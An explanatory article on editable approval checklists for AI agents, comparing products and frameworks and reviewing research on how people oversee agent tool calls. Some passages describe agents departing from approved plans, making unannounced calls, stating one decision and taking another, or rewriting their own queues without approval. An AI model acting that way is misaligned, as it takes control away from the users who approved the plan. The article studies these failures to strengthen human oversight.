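# Editable approval checklists for AI agents

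## What an editable approval checklist is

An editable approval checklist is a list of planned steps that an AI agent shows its user before carrying them out. The user can remove steps, reorder them or change what they act on, and the agent starts only once the user approves the result. Developers have built such lists into coding assistants, web-browsing prototypes and software for the control room of a particle accelerator. Because the user approves the steps in advance, they don't have to confirm every action separately during the run.

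### Agents, tool calls and steps

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can only produce text on its own. It becomes an agent when software lets it use tools such as a search function, an email account or a payment system. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent by its freedom to decide how to reach the user's goal, whereas an ordinary program follows a fixed script. In Anthropic's example, an agent processes receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses an expense category and submits the claim. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might pause and ask whether it should look up the expense policy.

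Each concrete action of this kind is a tool call. In the format *ToolSelf* (2026) uses, the model writes the tool's name and a set of named values, then waits for the tool's response. A call that issues a refund would include an order number, an amount and a currency, and the payment system would act on exactly those values.

A step is coarser. It is one line of the plan, in words meant for a person, and it may cover one tool call or many. Suppose a shop asks its agent to deal with a backlog of refund requests, and the agent proposes this:

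1. Read the 40 refund requests.
2. Check them against the orders (31 pass).
3. Refund those 31 customers $60 each, $1,860 in all.
4. Email the 31 customers that the shop has made the refund.
5. Post the total to the finance channel.
6. Archive the requests.

The agent can give the figure of 31 in advance because it looked through the requests and orders while drafting, without changing them. Step 5 takes a single tool call, while step 3 takes 31 if the payment system accepts refunds only one at a time, and each of those calls moves money.

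### Why the plan has to come first

Many agents have no such list to show. In the design known as ReAct, short for "reason and act", the agent works in a tight loop, which Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe as thought, action and observation. The model writes a thought about what to do next, makes a tool call, reads what comes back and starts again from there. *As Expected?* (2026) puts the choice of an action into one line:

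$$a_t = \pi(q, o_t, c_t)$$

Here $q$ is the task, $o_t$ is the latest observation, $c_t$ is the record of the run so far, and $\pi$ is the rule the model uses to choose a single action, $a_t$. When the shop's agent works this way, it first chooses only to read the requests. The user can't strike out the finance message at this point because the agent won't decide on that message until it sees how the refunds went.

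In a plan-then-execute agent, a planner, usually a strong model, turns the request into a structured plan, and an executor carries it out. Del Rosario and colleagues mention that the plan can be a list of numbered sentences, a set of machine-readable entries that each name a task and the tool it requires, or a graph of which steps depend on which. Each form exists as data before the executor makes its first call, so a program can display the plan and a person can edit it. Their design can also include a verifier, who inspects the plan before execution, and a refiner, who fixes the problems the verifier finds. A person can fill either role, and the user of an editable checklist fills both.

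Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) reached the same design for safety reasons. Their framework for building agents, Osprey, runs at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They objected that step-by-step agents leave few natural points for human oversight before a costly or irreversible action. Osprey therefore generates the complete plan before it calls any tool, and operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps. This review is optional and is switched on with a typed command.

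*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a fixed plan may become invalid when an early step fails, whereas a ReAct agent can adapt to a surprise at once. The usual remedy is replanning, in which the model rewrites some or all of the plan. This lets the task continue, but the agent is then following a list that the user has not approved.

The same guide describes a common hybrid, with a plan at the top level and a ReAct loop inside each step. With this hybrid, the user approves the line "check them against the orders" before the agent has chosen which calls to make under it.

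### One decision or a hundred

The older way to supervise an agent is per-action approval, in which the software stops at each tool call and the user allows or refuses it. The user sees the exact values, and the method works well on short tasks. Anthropic's products let people set the rule for each kind of action, so an agent might always be allowed to read a calendar but need approval to send an invitation.

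Suppose that in the refund run the shop requires approval for every call that changes something, and each call handles one item. The user then faces 103 prompts, for 31 refunds, 31 emails, one message and 40 archivings. Anthropic concedes that users shown such prompts "sometimes tune them out" when a task takes dozens of actions. To address this, its coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode that shows the whole plan at the start for the user to review, edit and approve. This is plan approval, one decision on the whole list before the run. Anthropic says users most want to exercise judgment on the overall strategy, but it is describing its own product and gives no figures.

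With per-action approval, a user approving the seventeenth refund sees one customer and one amount, while a user approving the whole plan sees that $1,860 will leave the account and that emails will follow, but may not see any of the 31 names. Users also can't reorder actions with per-action approval, because only one is pending at a time.

A designer can use both. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that even an agent with a plan pause for explicit approval before a critical action such as a financial transaction. A designer can write that pause into the list as a checkpoint, where the run stops until the user approves. In the shop's plan, the obvious place for one is between steps 2 and 3. The settings can also be separate. In xAI's *Plan mode*, a user who has switched on automatic approval still gets the plan to review.

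### Removing, reordering and changing

*The plan preview*, a short undated design lesson, describes the interface in its simplest form, a vertical list of steps with one button to approve them all. The user can uncheck a step, move it, or click into it to edit its target, which is whatever the step acts on, such as a file, recipient, account or site.

People have ordinary reasons for all of these edits. The shop's owner might remove the message in step 5 because the finance team already gets a daily report from the payment system. Or the owner might move it above step 3, so that finance hears about the $1,860 in time to object. Step 6 archives all 40 requests, including the nine that failed the check, whose senders may still be waiting for an answer, so the owner might change its target to the 31 that the shop has paid. The owner might also add a line to the email in step 4 saying that the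 money takes a few days to arrive.

In each case the owner knows something the agent does not. In an example from *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the agent plans to look for a Surface laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only microsoft.com officially sells it and changes the plan to use that site.

### Where the idea came from

Editable lists of pending actions are older than language models. Git, a widely used program for tracking versions of code, stores work as commits, which are saved sets of changes. Its rebase command replays a series of commits on top of a new starting point. In *Teach rebase an interactive mode*, Schindelin (2007) complained that rebase applied the changes with no chance to edit or rearrange them. The new mode opens a text file with one line per commit, containing a command word, the commit's identifying code and a short description.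 The user can move or delete lines, or change "pick" to "edit" to make the run stop at that commit, and Git then works through the edited list. Schindelin wrote that the descriptions are there "purely for your pleasure". Git identifies commits by their codes, so rewriting a description doesn't change the run.

Git's release notes for version 1.5.3 list the mode among the new options, and it is still in use. *Rewriting History*, a chapter of Git's handbook, shows how it looks now. The file has a warning in capitals that deleting a line loses the commit, and the chapter adds that later commits may depend on the deleted one and produce conflicts. A later patch, Galan's *git rebase -i*, added a check that can warn the user or halt the run when a line is missing, though it is off by default. That default is reasonable for Git because users can abort a rebase midway or recover the earlier version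 afterwards, whereas a shop that has sent out 31 refunds has no such command.

The language-model version appeared in 2023, when Cai, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Low-code LLM*, a paper from Microsoft Research Asia, put an editable flowchart between two models. A "Planning LLM" drafted a workflow in which every step had a name, a description and, where needed, a rule for jumping to another step. The user then edited the chart by clicking, dragging and typing. Six operations were available:

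- adding or removing steps
- rewording them
- changing their order
- adding or removing jumps
- expanding a step into a more detailed sub-workflow
- regenerating or confirming the whole

After the user confirmed the chart, the software turned it back into text and gave it to an "Executing LLM" with instructions to follow it strictly. Nothing else made the second model follow the plan. The evidence was also thin, with four pilot cases (an essay, a programming task, a hotel's virtual assistant and a résumé helper) and no user study. Cai and colleagues listed several limitations, including the extra mental effort for users, the burden of repairing a bad plan, and the assumption that users know the subject well enough to repair it. A year later, *An Empirical Study on Low-Code Programming* (2024) described the system as one of several language-model tools for low-code programming, which means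 building software mostly through visual editing.

GitHub, the code-hosting company, brought the idea to a far larger public with Copilot Workspace. The preview began on April 29, 2024, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Natural Language Coding Advances with Technical Preview of GitHub Copilot Workspace* (2024), and GitHub (2024) opened it to all paying Copilot customers on December 30. *Copilot Workspace*, a page by the company's research group, GitHub Next, explains that developers could edit at two points before the system wrote any code. They could first correct a specification, which had two lists describing the current and desired states of the code. They could then edit a plan, which named every file the system would create, modify or delete, with the actions for each. After an edit to either one, the system regenerated everything that followed it. GitHub Next argued for this design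 because large code suggestions are hard to check, and a developer who has already reviewed the plan knows which changes to expect and where.

The preview ended on May 30, 2025. In the closing notice, *Copilot Workspace Sunset*, idan (2025) wrote for GitHub Next that the techniques lived on in newer products, and did not blame the editable plan. He pointed users to the agent modes in the code editor VS Code and to the Copilot Coding Agent, but acknowledged that these were no "1:1 match". Many commenters regretted the closure, and several mentioned the loss of control. One never got decent edits out of the tool but wrote that "the whole process of planning felt really good". People who comment on a shutdown notice mostly liked the product, so this is weak evidence about users in general. Editable plans continued in research prototypes, including Magentic-UI and Cocoa, a tool for scientific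 research.

### Two open questions

Editable checklists differ in how far the edited list controls what runs. In Git it controls everything except the descriptions. In Low-code LLM it did so only as far as the second model followed its instructions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compares three arrangements. In the first, the agent works through a ReAct loop and declares no plan. In the second, it writes a plan and passes it to the same loop, but nothing enforces the plan. In the third, fixed code routes the plan to an executor built for that type of plan. A user looking at the checklist could not tell the second arrangement from the third, but under the second, the agent may still post the total in the finance channel after the owner deletes step 5.

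The user's approval also may not reflect a judgment, because the approve button works even if they haven't read the list. If the shop owner approves six reasonable-looking lines after only a glance, the software carries them out exactly as approved, paying out $1,860 and archiving nine unanswered requests.

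## What current products let users change

Most products that showed a plan in late 2026 let the user approve it, reject it, or ask in words for a different one. Few let the user handle the steps one at a time. The agent built by fal, a company that hosts AI models for making images, video and audio, has the fullest set of controls.

### fal's plan cards

When a request needs several steps, fal's agent puts a plan card in the chat before it generates anything. Simple requests run without one. The card is a titled, numbered list, and each step can carry the name of the AI model that will do the work, a short reason and a checkpoint. Suppose a user asks for a short advert for a coffee mug, and the card shows this:

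1. Generate a still picture of the mug.
2. Animate the picture into a clip.
3. Generate background music.
4. Combine the clip and the music.
5. Make a vertical version for phones.

The user can click a step's label to rename it, drag the step to another position, or use the controls on its row to add or remove steps. According to fal, removing a step also removes the steps that depend on it. Deleting step 1 would presumably also delete steps 2, 4 and 5, since they would have no picture to work on, and leave only the music. fal doesn't mention a warning before this happens or a way to undo it.

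fal's agent works from the edited plan, so renaming step 2 to "animate the picture slowly" gives it a new instruction, whereas the descriptions in Git's list have no effect on the run. The agent still prepares the input for each run itself, and fal doesn't describe a way to set the clip's length or exact prompt on the card.

The model is the only exact setting on the card. By default, the agent picks a model by following fal's current recommendations for the task, media type and resolution, which fal updates as new models come out. A user can pin a particular model to a step, and the agent will not replace it.

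The user can also switch on a checkpoint at any step. In the advert, a checkpoint on step 2 would let the user see the still picture before paying for video. fal describes this as a hard stop that the agent cannot pass without approval. Each approval works once, so the user doesn't have to approve the same step twice. A run that would exceed a spending cap also waits for approval, even if its step has no checkpoint, and the agent can't submit more runs in that chat while it waits.

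Users can keep editing after the run starts. Every remaining step becomes a row in a queue, where the user can drag it, change its text or cancel it while earlier steps are still running. According to fal, pressing the stop button once halts the queue, and pressing it again cancels the generations already under way. Steps that depended on a cancelled generation stay in the queue, marked as waiting on a stopped run, whereas removing a step from the plan also deletes the steps that depend on it.

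The agent can edit the queue too. If the user sends a message during the run, the agent checks the queued work against it and may change, remove or reorder its own rows, but never the user's messages. fal doesn't say whether the user has to approve the result, so a user who approved five steps and then typed a passing remark might end up with a list they hadn't approved.

For larger changes, the user types a request into a text box on the card. The agent then posts a new version of the plan as a separate card at the bottom of the chat, and the old card freezes and links to the latest one. This makes it hard to run an outdated plan by mistake. "Cancel plan" also leads to a new version, because the agent treats it as feedback.

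### Notes to the agent

In other products, only the model edits the plan. Obvious makes an agent for research, analysis and producing documents. Its plan card lists objectives in order, and each one opens to show smaller pieces of work. According to Obvious' *Plans & Approval Workflows* (2026), the user can open an objective and write a note on it, such as a request to use only internal data. Once the card has a note, its "Approve" button changes to "Request changes". The agent then receives all the notes as one message and rewrites the plan.

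Obvious tells users that the agent revises only the steps they flagged, but doesn't explain what prevents it from changing the others, so a careful user would have to reread the whole card to check for other changes. Users can't attach notes to the smaller pieces of work, so they have to write any objection to one on the objective above it.

Obvious does give the user direct control over pauses. For each objective, the user can have the agent stop before it, stop after it or not stop at all, which is the default. The user can also allow, ask to review or block kinds of action, such as sending messages. Blocking a kind of action works differently from removing a step. If the refund shop from the earlier example blocked sending messages, it would probably lose both the customer emails and the note to the finance channel, while the steps stayed on the card.

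Users can also set a time limit on a pause and choose, when they approve the plan, what happens if they don't respond in time. If they choose to let the step proceed, an unanswered checkpoint only delays it.

Salesforce's coding assistant, Agentforce Vibes, has a more detailed plan and fewer controls. The plan gives the context, goals, overall approach and numbered tasks with expected outcomes and file paths. It also lists "non-goals", the things the agent will leave alone, which a user would have to guess from a list of steps. To change the plan, the user gives feedback in chat and the agent edits it. The user then clicks "Approve Plan". Salesforce describes no way to edit a task directly. It also warns that the plan may need adjusting if the project is changed manually between approval and execution.

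Junie, a coding agent from JetBrains, similarly updates its plan when the user's requirements change, and starts implementing once the user confirms.

These products differ in who decides whether to make a plan. Salesforce and Junie let users switch on plan mode before typing a request. Obvious's agent decides whether the work is complex enough to need a plan, and fal's agent skips the plan card for requests it treats as simple. With xAI's coding agent, the user can ask for a plan, but the agent can also enter plan mode unprompted when a task looks ambiguous. When the agent decides, users can't count on having a list to edit.

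### Plans in a text file

A text file, as in Git's rebase, is an easy way to make a plan editable because it needs no special buttons. The assistant in Unity, a widely used video game engine, works partly this way. According to Unity's *Create and approve implementation plans with Plan mode*, the user can approve the plan, deny it or give feedback, and can ask the assistant to change or reorder steps. The assistant also saves the plan as a file in the project folder, where the user can edit it outside the assistant's window.

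After approval, the assistant asks again whether it should begin. That pause would be a natural time to edit the file, but Unity doesn't say whether the assistant rereads it before starting. If the assistant doesn't, it could still carry out a step that the developer had deleted.

In Anthropic's Claude Code, the user can press Ctrl+G to open a finished plan in a text editor and change it before Claude proceeds. The user then either approves the plan or continues planning. Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan, so Anthropic tells users who want to leave to press Escape first.

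Approving a plan in Claude Code ends plan mode and sets how much the agent may do without asking. The user can review each file edit by hand or start in auto mode, where a second model checks actions as they come up and blocks those that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure, or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. Most new sessions now also begin in auto mode. Anthropic does not describe any check of each action against the lines of the plan.

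Armin Ronacher (2025) found that, as of December 2025, plan mode consisted mainly of a short predefined prompt and a plan file. The model writes the plan to the file, then calls a tool to signal that it is ready for review. If that is right, the model could still carry out a step the user had deleted. Ronacher also noted that the model still had its file-editing tools during planning. Anthropic now states that edits stay blocked until approval, except in terminal sessions where the user has enabled the option to bypass permissions.

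OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a plan mode that gathers context and asks clarifying questions before proposing anything. The *Codex Manual* suggests advanced users set up a template file, PLANS.md, for longer work. Codex has dozens of typed commands, including one to enter plan mode and one to copy the finished plan, but *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists none for removing or moving a single step.

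### Research and browser agents

ChatGPT and Gemini both show an editable plan for long research tasks, in which the agent reads many sources and writes a report. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can modify the plan before the research begins and interrupt the research later to change its focus or sources. OpenAI doesn't describe how the editing works. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes an "Edit plan" button next to "Start research". According to Popular Science's *How to use Google Deep Research to save hours of time*, the user doesn't edit the plan directly, because the button returns them to the chat, where each suggestion produces a revised plan.

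A bad plan does little harm in either product. Gemini usually takes five to ten minutes to produce a report, and ChatGPT's deep research can read from connected apps but not write to them. A bad step therefore wastes some time or weakens the report, whereas a bad step in the shop's plan sends money to the wrong people.

Browser agents carry more risk because they can click and type on live websites. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes two versions of the panel its browser agent runs in. In the older one, with manual approval switched on, Claude first shows a plan with the websites it wants to use and the approach it will take. The user can't edit the plan directly, but can approve it or click "Make changes", which rejects the plan and lets the user write a new prompt. After approval, Claude can use the listed websites but has to ask before it visits any other.

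The newer panel makes no plan. By default, it runs in an automatic mode, in which Claude reviews its own actions for safety. With manual approval, Claude may ask a question or two and then requests permission for each action. The user can allow the action once, allow all actions on that website, or deny it. Anthropic's Enterprise customers keep the older panel, which has plan approval, until an administrator enables the new one. Anthropic's coding agent still uses plans.

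### Changing the values of a tool call

Frameworks that developers use to build their own agents let the user type a new refund amount into a field when approving an individual action. None of the plans above offers this control.

In July 2026, Laravel, a web application framework, added a feature to its AI toolkit that lets people "approve, deny, or modify" calls.

Before the Laravel AI SDK added tool approval, there was no way to step in once an agent had started using its tools, according to Laravel's *Everything we announced at Laracon US 2026*. Developers mark the tools that need approval and can add a condition. In an example from Laravel News' *Laravel AI SDK Adds Human-in-the-Loop Tool Approval*, refunds over $20 need a manager's approval. Under that rule, all 31 of the shop's $60 refunds would pause. Van Johnson (2026) points out in *Laravel AI SDK Ships a Human-in-the-Loop API for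 Approving Agent Tool Calls* that a reviewer may prefer to reduce a refund rather than refuse it.

The reviewer has to decide on every call waiting for approval, though the developer can offer a shortcut that approves or rejects all the remaining ones at once. Calls that don't need approval run immediately. If the model requests a refund and an email together, and only refunds need approval, the email goes out right away. The customer could read that the money is on its way while the reviewer is still deciding whether to send it.

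LangChain, another framework for building agents, lets the reviewer approve a tool call, edit it, reject it or, where the agent has asked a question, answer in the tool's place. According to LangChain, an edit can replace the tool itself as well as change the values. For some tools, the software checks the edited values against the expected format before accepting them, so a reviewer who leaves out a required field gets an error and can try again.

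LangChain advises reviewers to keep their edits small, because after a large one the model may reconsider its approach and run the tool several times or do something unexpected. For instance, if a manager cuts a refund from $60 to $25, the agent might try to send the missing $35 later. In one of its two modes, LangChain by default tells the model, in a note added to the result, that a person replaced the call.

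Two of LangChain's warnings concern approvals that fail to hold:

- A developer can write a rule for which calls pause, and LangChain applies the rule again when the agent resumes. If the rule no longer asks for a pause, the tool runs and LangChain ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection.
- If an application sends several decisions together and one is invalid, the other tools can run while their requests still appear to be waiting. Answering those requests again runs the tools twice, which in the shop would mean paying customers twice.

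Amazon's Bedrock service offers a simple confirmation and an editable one. In the simple version, the user can only confirm or deny the action. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends this as a protection against malicious instructions hidden in data. In the editable version, called return of control, the agent prepares the call and the developer's application runs it, so the application can first show the values in a form for the user to edit. In AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, an employee asks for three days off, notices that the start date falls on a Sunday, and corrects it before submitting.

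The same example shows a danger in letting users edit values after the agent has checked them. The agent checks the three days against the employee's balance of five before showing the form. If the employee then changes the three to 100, the agent doesn't check again, so the application has to catch the error. TanStack's *Tool Approval* describes a library for web developers in which the server validates the whole decision again before the tool runs. That catches a value of the wrong type, but a limit such as the employee's balance would need its own rule.

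Not every framework lets users edit a tool's input. In n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools*, users can only approve the tool with the exact input the AI chose or cancel it.

### Common and rare controls

The table compares the main products and frameworks. "Not stated" means the maker doesn't describe the control, though the product may still have it. The last four rows concern single tool calls rather than a list, and the developer decides where the software pauses.

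| Product | Remove a step | Reorder | Edit text | Edit exact values | Set checkpoints | Does software enforce the edited plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fal, plan card | Yes, with its dependents | Yes, by dragging | Yes | Model only | Yes, on any step | Checkpoints and pinned models; otherwise not stated |
| Obvious | By asking | Not stated | By asking | Not stated | Yes, before or after an objective | Pauses; otherwise not stated |
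| Unity, Assistant | In the saved file | By asking, or in the file | By asking, or in the file | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Salesforce, Agentforce Vibes | By asking | Not stated | By asking | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | In a text editor | In a text editor | In a text editor | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude in Chrome (older panel) | By a new prompt | Not stated | By a new prompt | Not stated | Not stated | New websites need approval |
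| OpenAI, deep research | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, method not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google, Deep Research | Not stated | Not stated | By asking | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| LangChain | Reject a call | No list | No list | Yes | By the developer | That call only, with the exceptions above |
| Laravel News, on Laravel | Reject a call | No list | No list | Yes | By the developer | That call only |
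| AWS, return of control | Application decides | No list | No list | Yes | By the developer | Application runs the final values |
| AWS, user confirmation | Deny a call | No list | No list | No | By the developer | That call only |

Many products let users change a plan by asking for a rewrite, but few let them drag steps. Only fal and Obvious describe a checkpoint that users can place on a step they choose. fal is also the only product in the table that automatically removes dependent steps. Flux, a small open-source framework not in the table, lets a developer's program return a modified list of steps, including which step depends on which, before the plan takes effect.

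Users can edit exact values mostly in the frameworks, and only once the agent reaches the tool call that uses them. The shop's owner could rewrite "refund those 31 customers $60 each" in a plan, but would have to wait until a particular customer's refund came up to correct that amount in its own field.

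## What each step must show

Users need to see what is wrong with a step before they can correct it. The label, model and short reason on a fal plan card are probably enough for a picture or a clip, since the user can throw away a bad one. A step that sends money or messages has to show more.

### From "process refunds" to a step the user can judge

*The plan preview* recommends writing each step as a verb and an object, and marking any step that reads from an outside system, changes something or costs money. If the user can undo the step only for a while, the mark should give the deadline. In the lesson's sample plan, a post to the chat service Slack is marked as reversible within 60 minutes. With exact targets and quantities added, a step should show:

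- the action
- the exact target
- the amount of money or number of items
- whether data leaves the user's own systems
- whether the user can undo the action, and until when
- the cost

Suppose the agent in the refund shop had written its third step as "Process refunds". The owner couldn't tell whether the agent was about to pay people or only sort their requests. If the shop takes card payments through Stripe, a payment company, an adequate version might look like this:

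> Refund 31 customers $60 each, $1,860 in all. (Show names and orders) The money goes back to the card each customer paid with, and Stripe emails each customer about the refund. You may be able to cancel a refund on Stripe's website for a short time. After that, you would have to charge the customer again. Stripe keeps its fees from the original payments.

The list of names lets the owner spot a customer who has already accepted a replacement, or one who appears twice. The amount matters because, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a refund request that leaves it out returns the whole payment. A customer who returned a $60 jacket from a $200 order would get $200. Stripe's API takes amounts in cents, so an agent that enters "60" for the jacket would refund only 60 cents. The owner would notice "$0.60 each" but might not notice a bare "60".

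The total lets the owner check that the account can cover the refunds. If the balance is too low, Stripe holds card refunds as pending, and the email in step 4 would tell customers about refunds that hadn't gone through. The line about Stripe's own email lets the owner check whether customers would get the same news twice. Stripe sends that email only if the shop has turned the setting on and has the customer's address on file. If so, the owner might delete step 4.

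The deadline for undoing a step is easy to get wrong. Stripe's *Canceling a refund* describes a "very short window" for canceling card refunds, and only some qualify. A person has to cancel them in Stripe's Dashboard because Stripe doesn't let programs do it, so the agent could send 31 refunds it can't take back. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests marking actions green if they are easy to undo, yellow if hard and red if impossible. A card refund would start out yellow at best and soon turn red, so the color needs a deadline next to it.

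The last line shows that the refunds cost the shop slightly more than the sales brought in. That probably wouldn't change the owner's mind about refunding 31 unhappy customers, but it might if the agent proposed to refund and recharge hundreds of people to correct a small pricing error.

Some of these details could come with the tools. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider attach four yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads, makes destructive changes, can safely repeat a call, and reaches outside systems. A tool with no hints counts as risky on all four. In March 2026, the project acknowledged that no application showed these hints in its approval prompts. It also warned that a provider can lie, for example by labeling a tool as read-only when it deletes files. The hints don't cover amounts, deadlines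 or prices, so a designer would have to add those for each tool.

*The plan preview* labels any step that creates, sends or modifies something "destructive", which would put the label on four of the shop's six steps. Model Context Protocol reserves the word for changes that do more than add something. If the finance message and the refunds carry the same warning, it doesn't help the owner decide which one to look at.

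Even a step that only reads can send data out. If the shop's orders sit in another company's system, checking the requests against them may send customers' names to that company. The Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), advises applications to show users a tool's inputs before the call, so that users can catch such leaks.

### How much one step should cover

The agent could have put the whole job on one line, "Clear the refund backlog", or listed every tool call, including 103 that change something. Zhu and Cai (2026) explain in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a call, and a user who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

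One serious mistake in the shop's plan is archiving the nine unanswered requests along with the rest. "Clear the refund backlog" doesn't show this mistake, and a list of tool calls spreads it across nine rows that look just like the 31 harmless ones around them.

A reasonable rule is to group calls only when they do the same thing, to the same kind of target, with the same consequences. Steps 1 and 2 could share a line because both only read. Step 6, "Archive the requests", should become two steps:

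- Archive the 31 requests that the shop has paid.
- Archive the 9 requests that failed the check, without a reply.

The owner would probably uncheck the second one at once.

The line should also show unusual values. If one of the 31 refunds were $600, it should say "Refund 30 customers $60 each and one customer $600", because "Refund 31 customers, $2,400 in all" would hide the large refund. The individual calls can stay folded under the line for anyone who wants to check them.

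*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends matching human decisions to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action, and lists batch review as one option. The same principle works for the size of checklist steps, with broad steps for harmless work and narrow ones for payments. Zhu and Cai want researchers to plant errors and measure whether people find them, which would be a good way to test this rule.

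### Sentences people can edit and calls software can enforce

Most people would rather change "$60" to "$50" in a sentence than edit code, but software can't reliably enforce a sentence. Zhu and Cai give the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and leaves unclear whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. They argue that software should translate such requests into enforceable terms, such as named resources, permitted operations, and limits on value and time.

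*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found a similar trade-off in a survey of 21 proposed systems for setting an agent's permissions. Twelve of the systems tried to spare users effort, for example by letting them write rules in ordinary language or by predicting the rules from the user's request. Of those 12, five enforced the rules without relying on a model's judgment and two expressed them in a formal language, but none did both. Michael and Roesner think a system could do both while still sparing users effort. Permissions are usually broader than the steps of a single plan, but the same problem arises when a user edits a plan in words and the software has to enforce the result.

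A step can carry both forms. For one of the 31 refunds, the user would see "Refund $60 for order 1042", and the software would hold a structured call:

```
{
  "name": "create_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order": "1042",
    "amount_in_cents": 6000
  }
}
```

This call follows the Model Context Protocol format, in which each tool has a published list of input fields and their types. Software can reject the call if the amount is missing, or compare the amount with a limit, but it can't do either with the sentence.

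The call alone wouldn't be enough for the user, either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts 31 reports of approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

When a step is written as both a sentence and a call, the two can disagree. The simplest case is an edit that changes only one of them. If the owner changes the sentence to $50 but the software leaves 6000 cents in the call, the customer gets $60.

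The model can also write a call that doesn't match the sentence. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) distinguishes picking the wrong tool from giving the right tool the wrong values. In its example of the wrong tool, a user asks to request $30 and the agent proposes a transfer that would send money instead. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) adds calls that the agent announces but never makes and calls that it makes without announcing. An unannounced call would have no line on the checklist for the user to uncheck.

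The call can also allow more than the sentence describes. An earlier version of AP2, a protocol that lets agents pay for things, included an example with the description "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". The fields that software could enforce required a refundable purchase and set an expiry time, but the fields for merchants and products were empty. Software that checked only the fields would presumably accept refundable blue shoes in the wrong size. A user who read only the description would think the agent had less freedom than it did.

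Finally, software between the model and the tool can change a call after the user has seen it. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes this layer filling in defaults, rewriting values and replacing placeholders. The changed call can fit the tool's format and still do the wrong thing. In one case the layer failed to replace a placeholder, and the agent submitted the placeholder text as the answer to a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. Similarly, Stripe issues a full refund if the call leaves out the amount. The checklist should therefore show values after the software has filled in the defaults.

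Models may fairly rarely act differently from what they announce if they announce it in a fixed format. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared models' stated decisions with the actions they then took. When Haiku and Flash-Lite put the decision in an explicit tag, it differed from the action in 0.7% and 1.8% of cases. When software tried to extract the decision from the models' free text, the rates rose to 26.4% and 22.0%, largely because the software picked up options that the models had mentioned but rejected. If the lower rates held for the shop's 103 calls, about one or two would differ from what the agent had announced. The higher rates suggest that it is risky to have software work out what a step permits from its description.

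It is safer to treat the call as the master copy and have ordinary code write the sentence from it. If the user changes the amount field from $60 to $50, the code updates both the call and the sentence. If the user types a new instruction, the model can propose new values, and the user sees the resulting sentence before approving. HashiCorp's Terraform, a program that sets up servers from configuration files, already reports its plans in two forms. One example message in the *Machine-readable UI Output Reference* contains both the sentence "Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy" and the same three counts as separate fields.

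This method can't cover a step like "make the email sound apologetic", because no field can capture it. Such a step needs free text, and the user should know that software isn't enforcing it. Even where the two forms match, the software has to tie the approval to the exact values, which is called binding. In a later version of AP2, the agent assembles the contents of a purchase, a trusted screen obtains the user's signature, and ordinary code must do all the checking.

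### The Cumulative Consent Ledger study

A step can be exact and still mislead the user if an earlier step made it harmful. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to a recipient the user has approved. The request looks fine, but the agent built the file from data the user had said not to send out. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested whether a better approval screen, which they called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, helps people catch such cases.

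Eighty people each used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. After two practice rounds, each person made 12 decisions on actions an agent proposed, for 960 decisions in all. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with workflows of up to 12 steps. Half of the proposals were legitimate, and half broke a restriction the user had set. Some of the unsafe proposals were recognizable from the proposed action alone, while others were recognizable only in light of earlier steps.

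The four interfaces showed increasing amounts of help:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The second interface added the exact values of the tool call.
- The third added the user's original restriction and a log of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- The ledger showed the same facts as the third, organized around the consequence of the action.

The ledger showed the user's restriction word for word at the top, with the history and the exact pending action below it. A statement just above the buttons described what the action would do given the earlier steps. The screen highlighted the events behind that statement, and people could open them to check. It never showed whether the action broke the restriction.

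The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of proposals that people approved but should have refused. An interface could reduce this rate to zero by frightening people into refusing everything, so Hossain and colleagues also measured the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless proposals that people approved.

| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Questions answered correctly | Median time per decision | Workload score |
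|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Restriction and time-ordered log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The questions tested how well people understood the situation. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means a more demanding task.

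Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. Showing exact values alone was associated with a drop of almost 12 points, and each decision took about seven seconds longer. Adding the restriction and log was associated with a further drop of about 11 points, but people took longer and found the work much harder.

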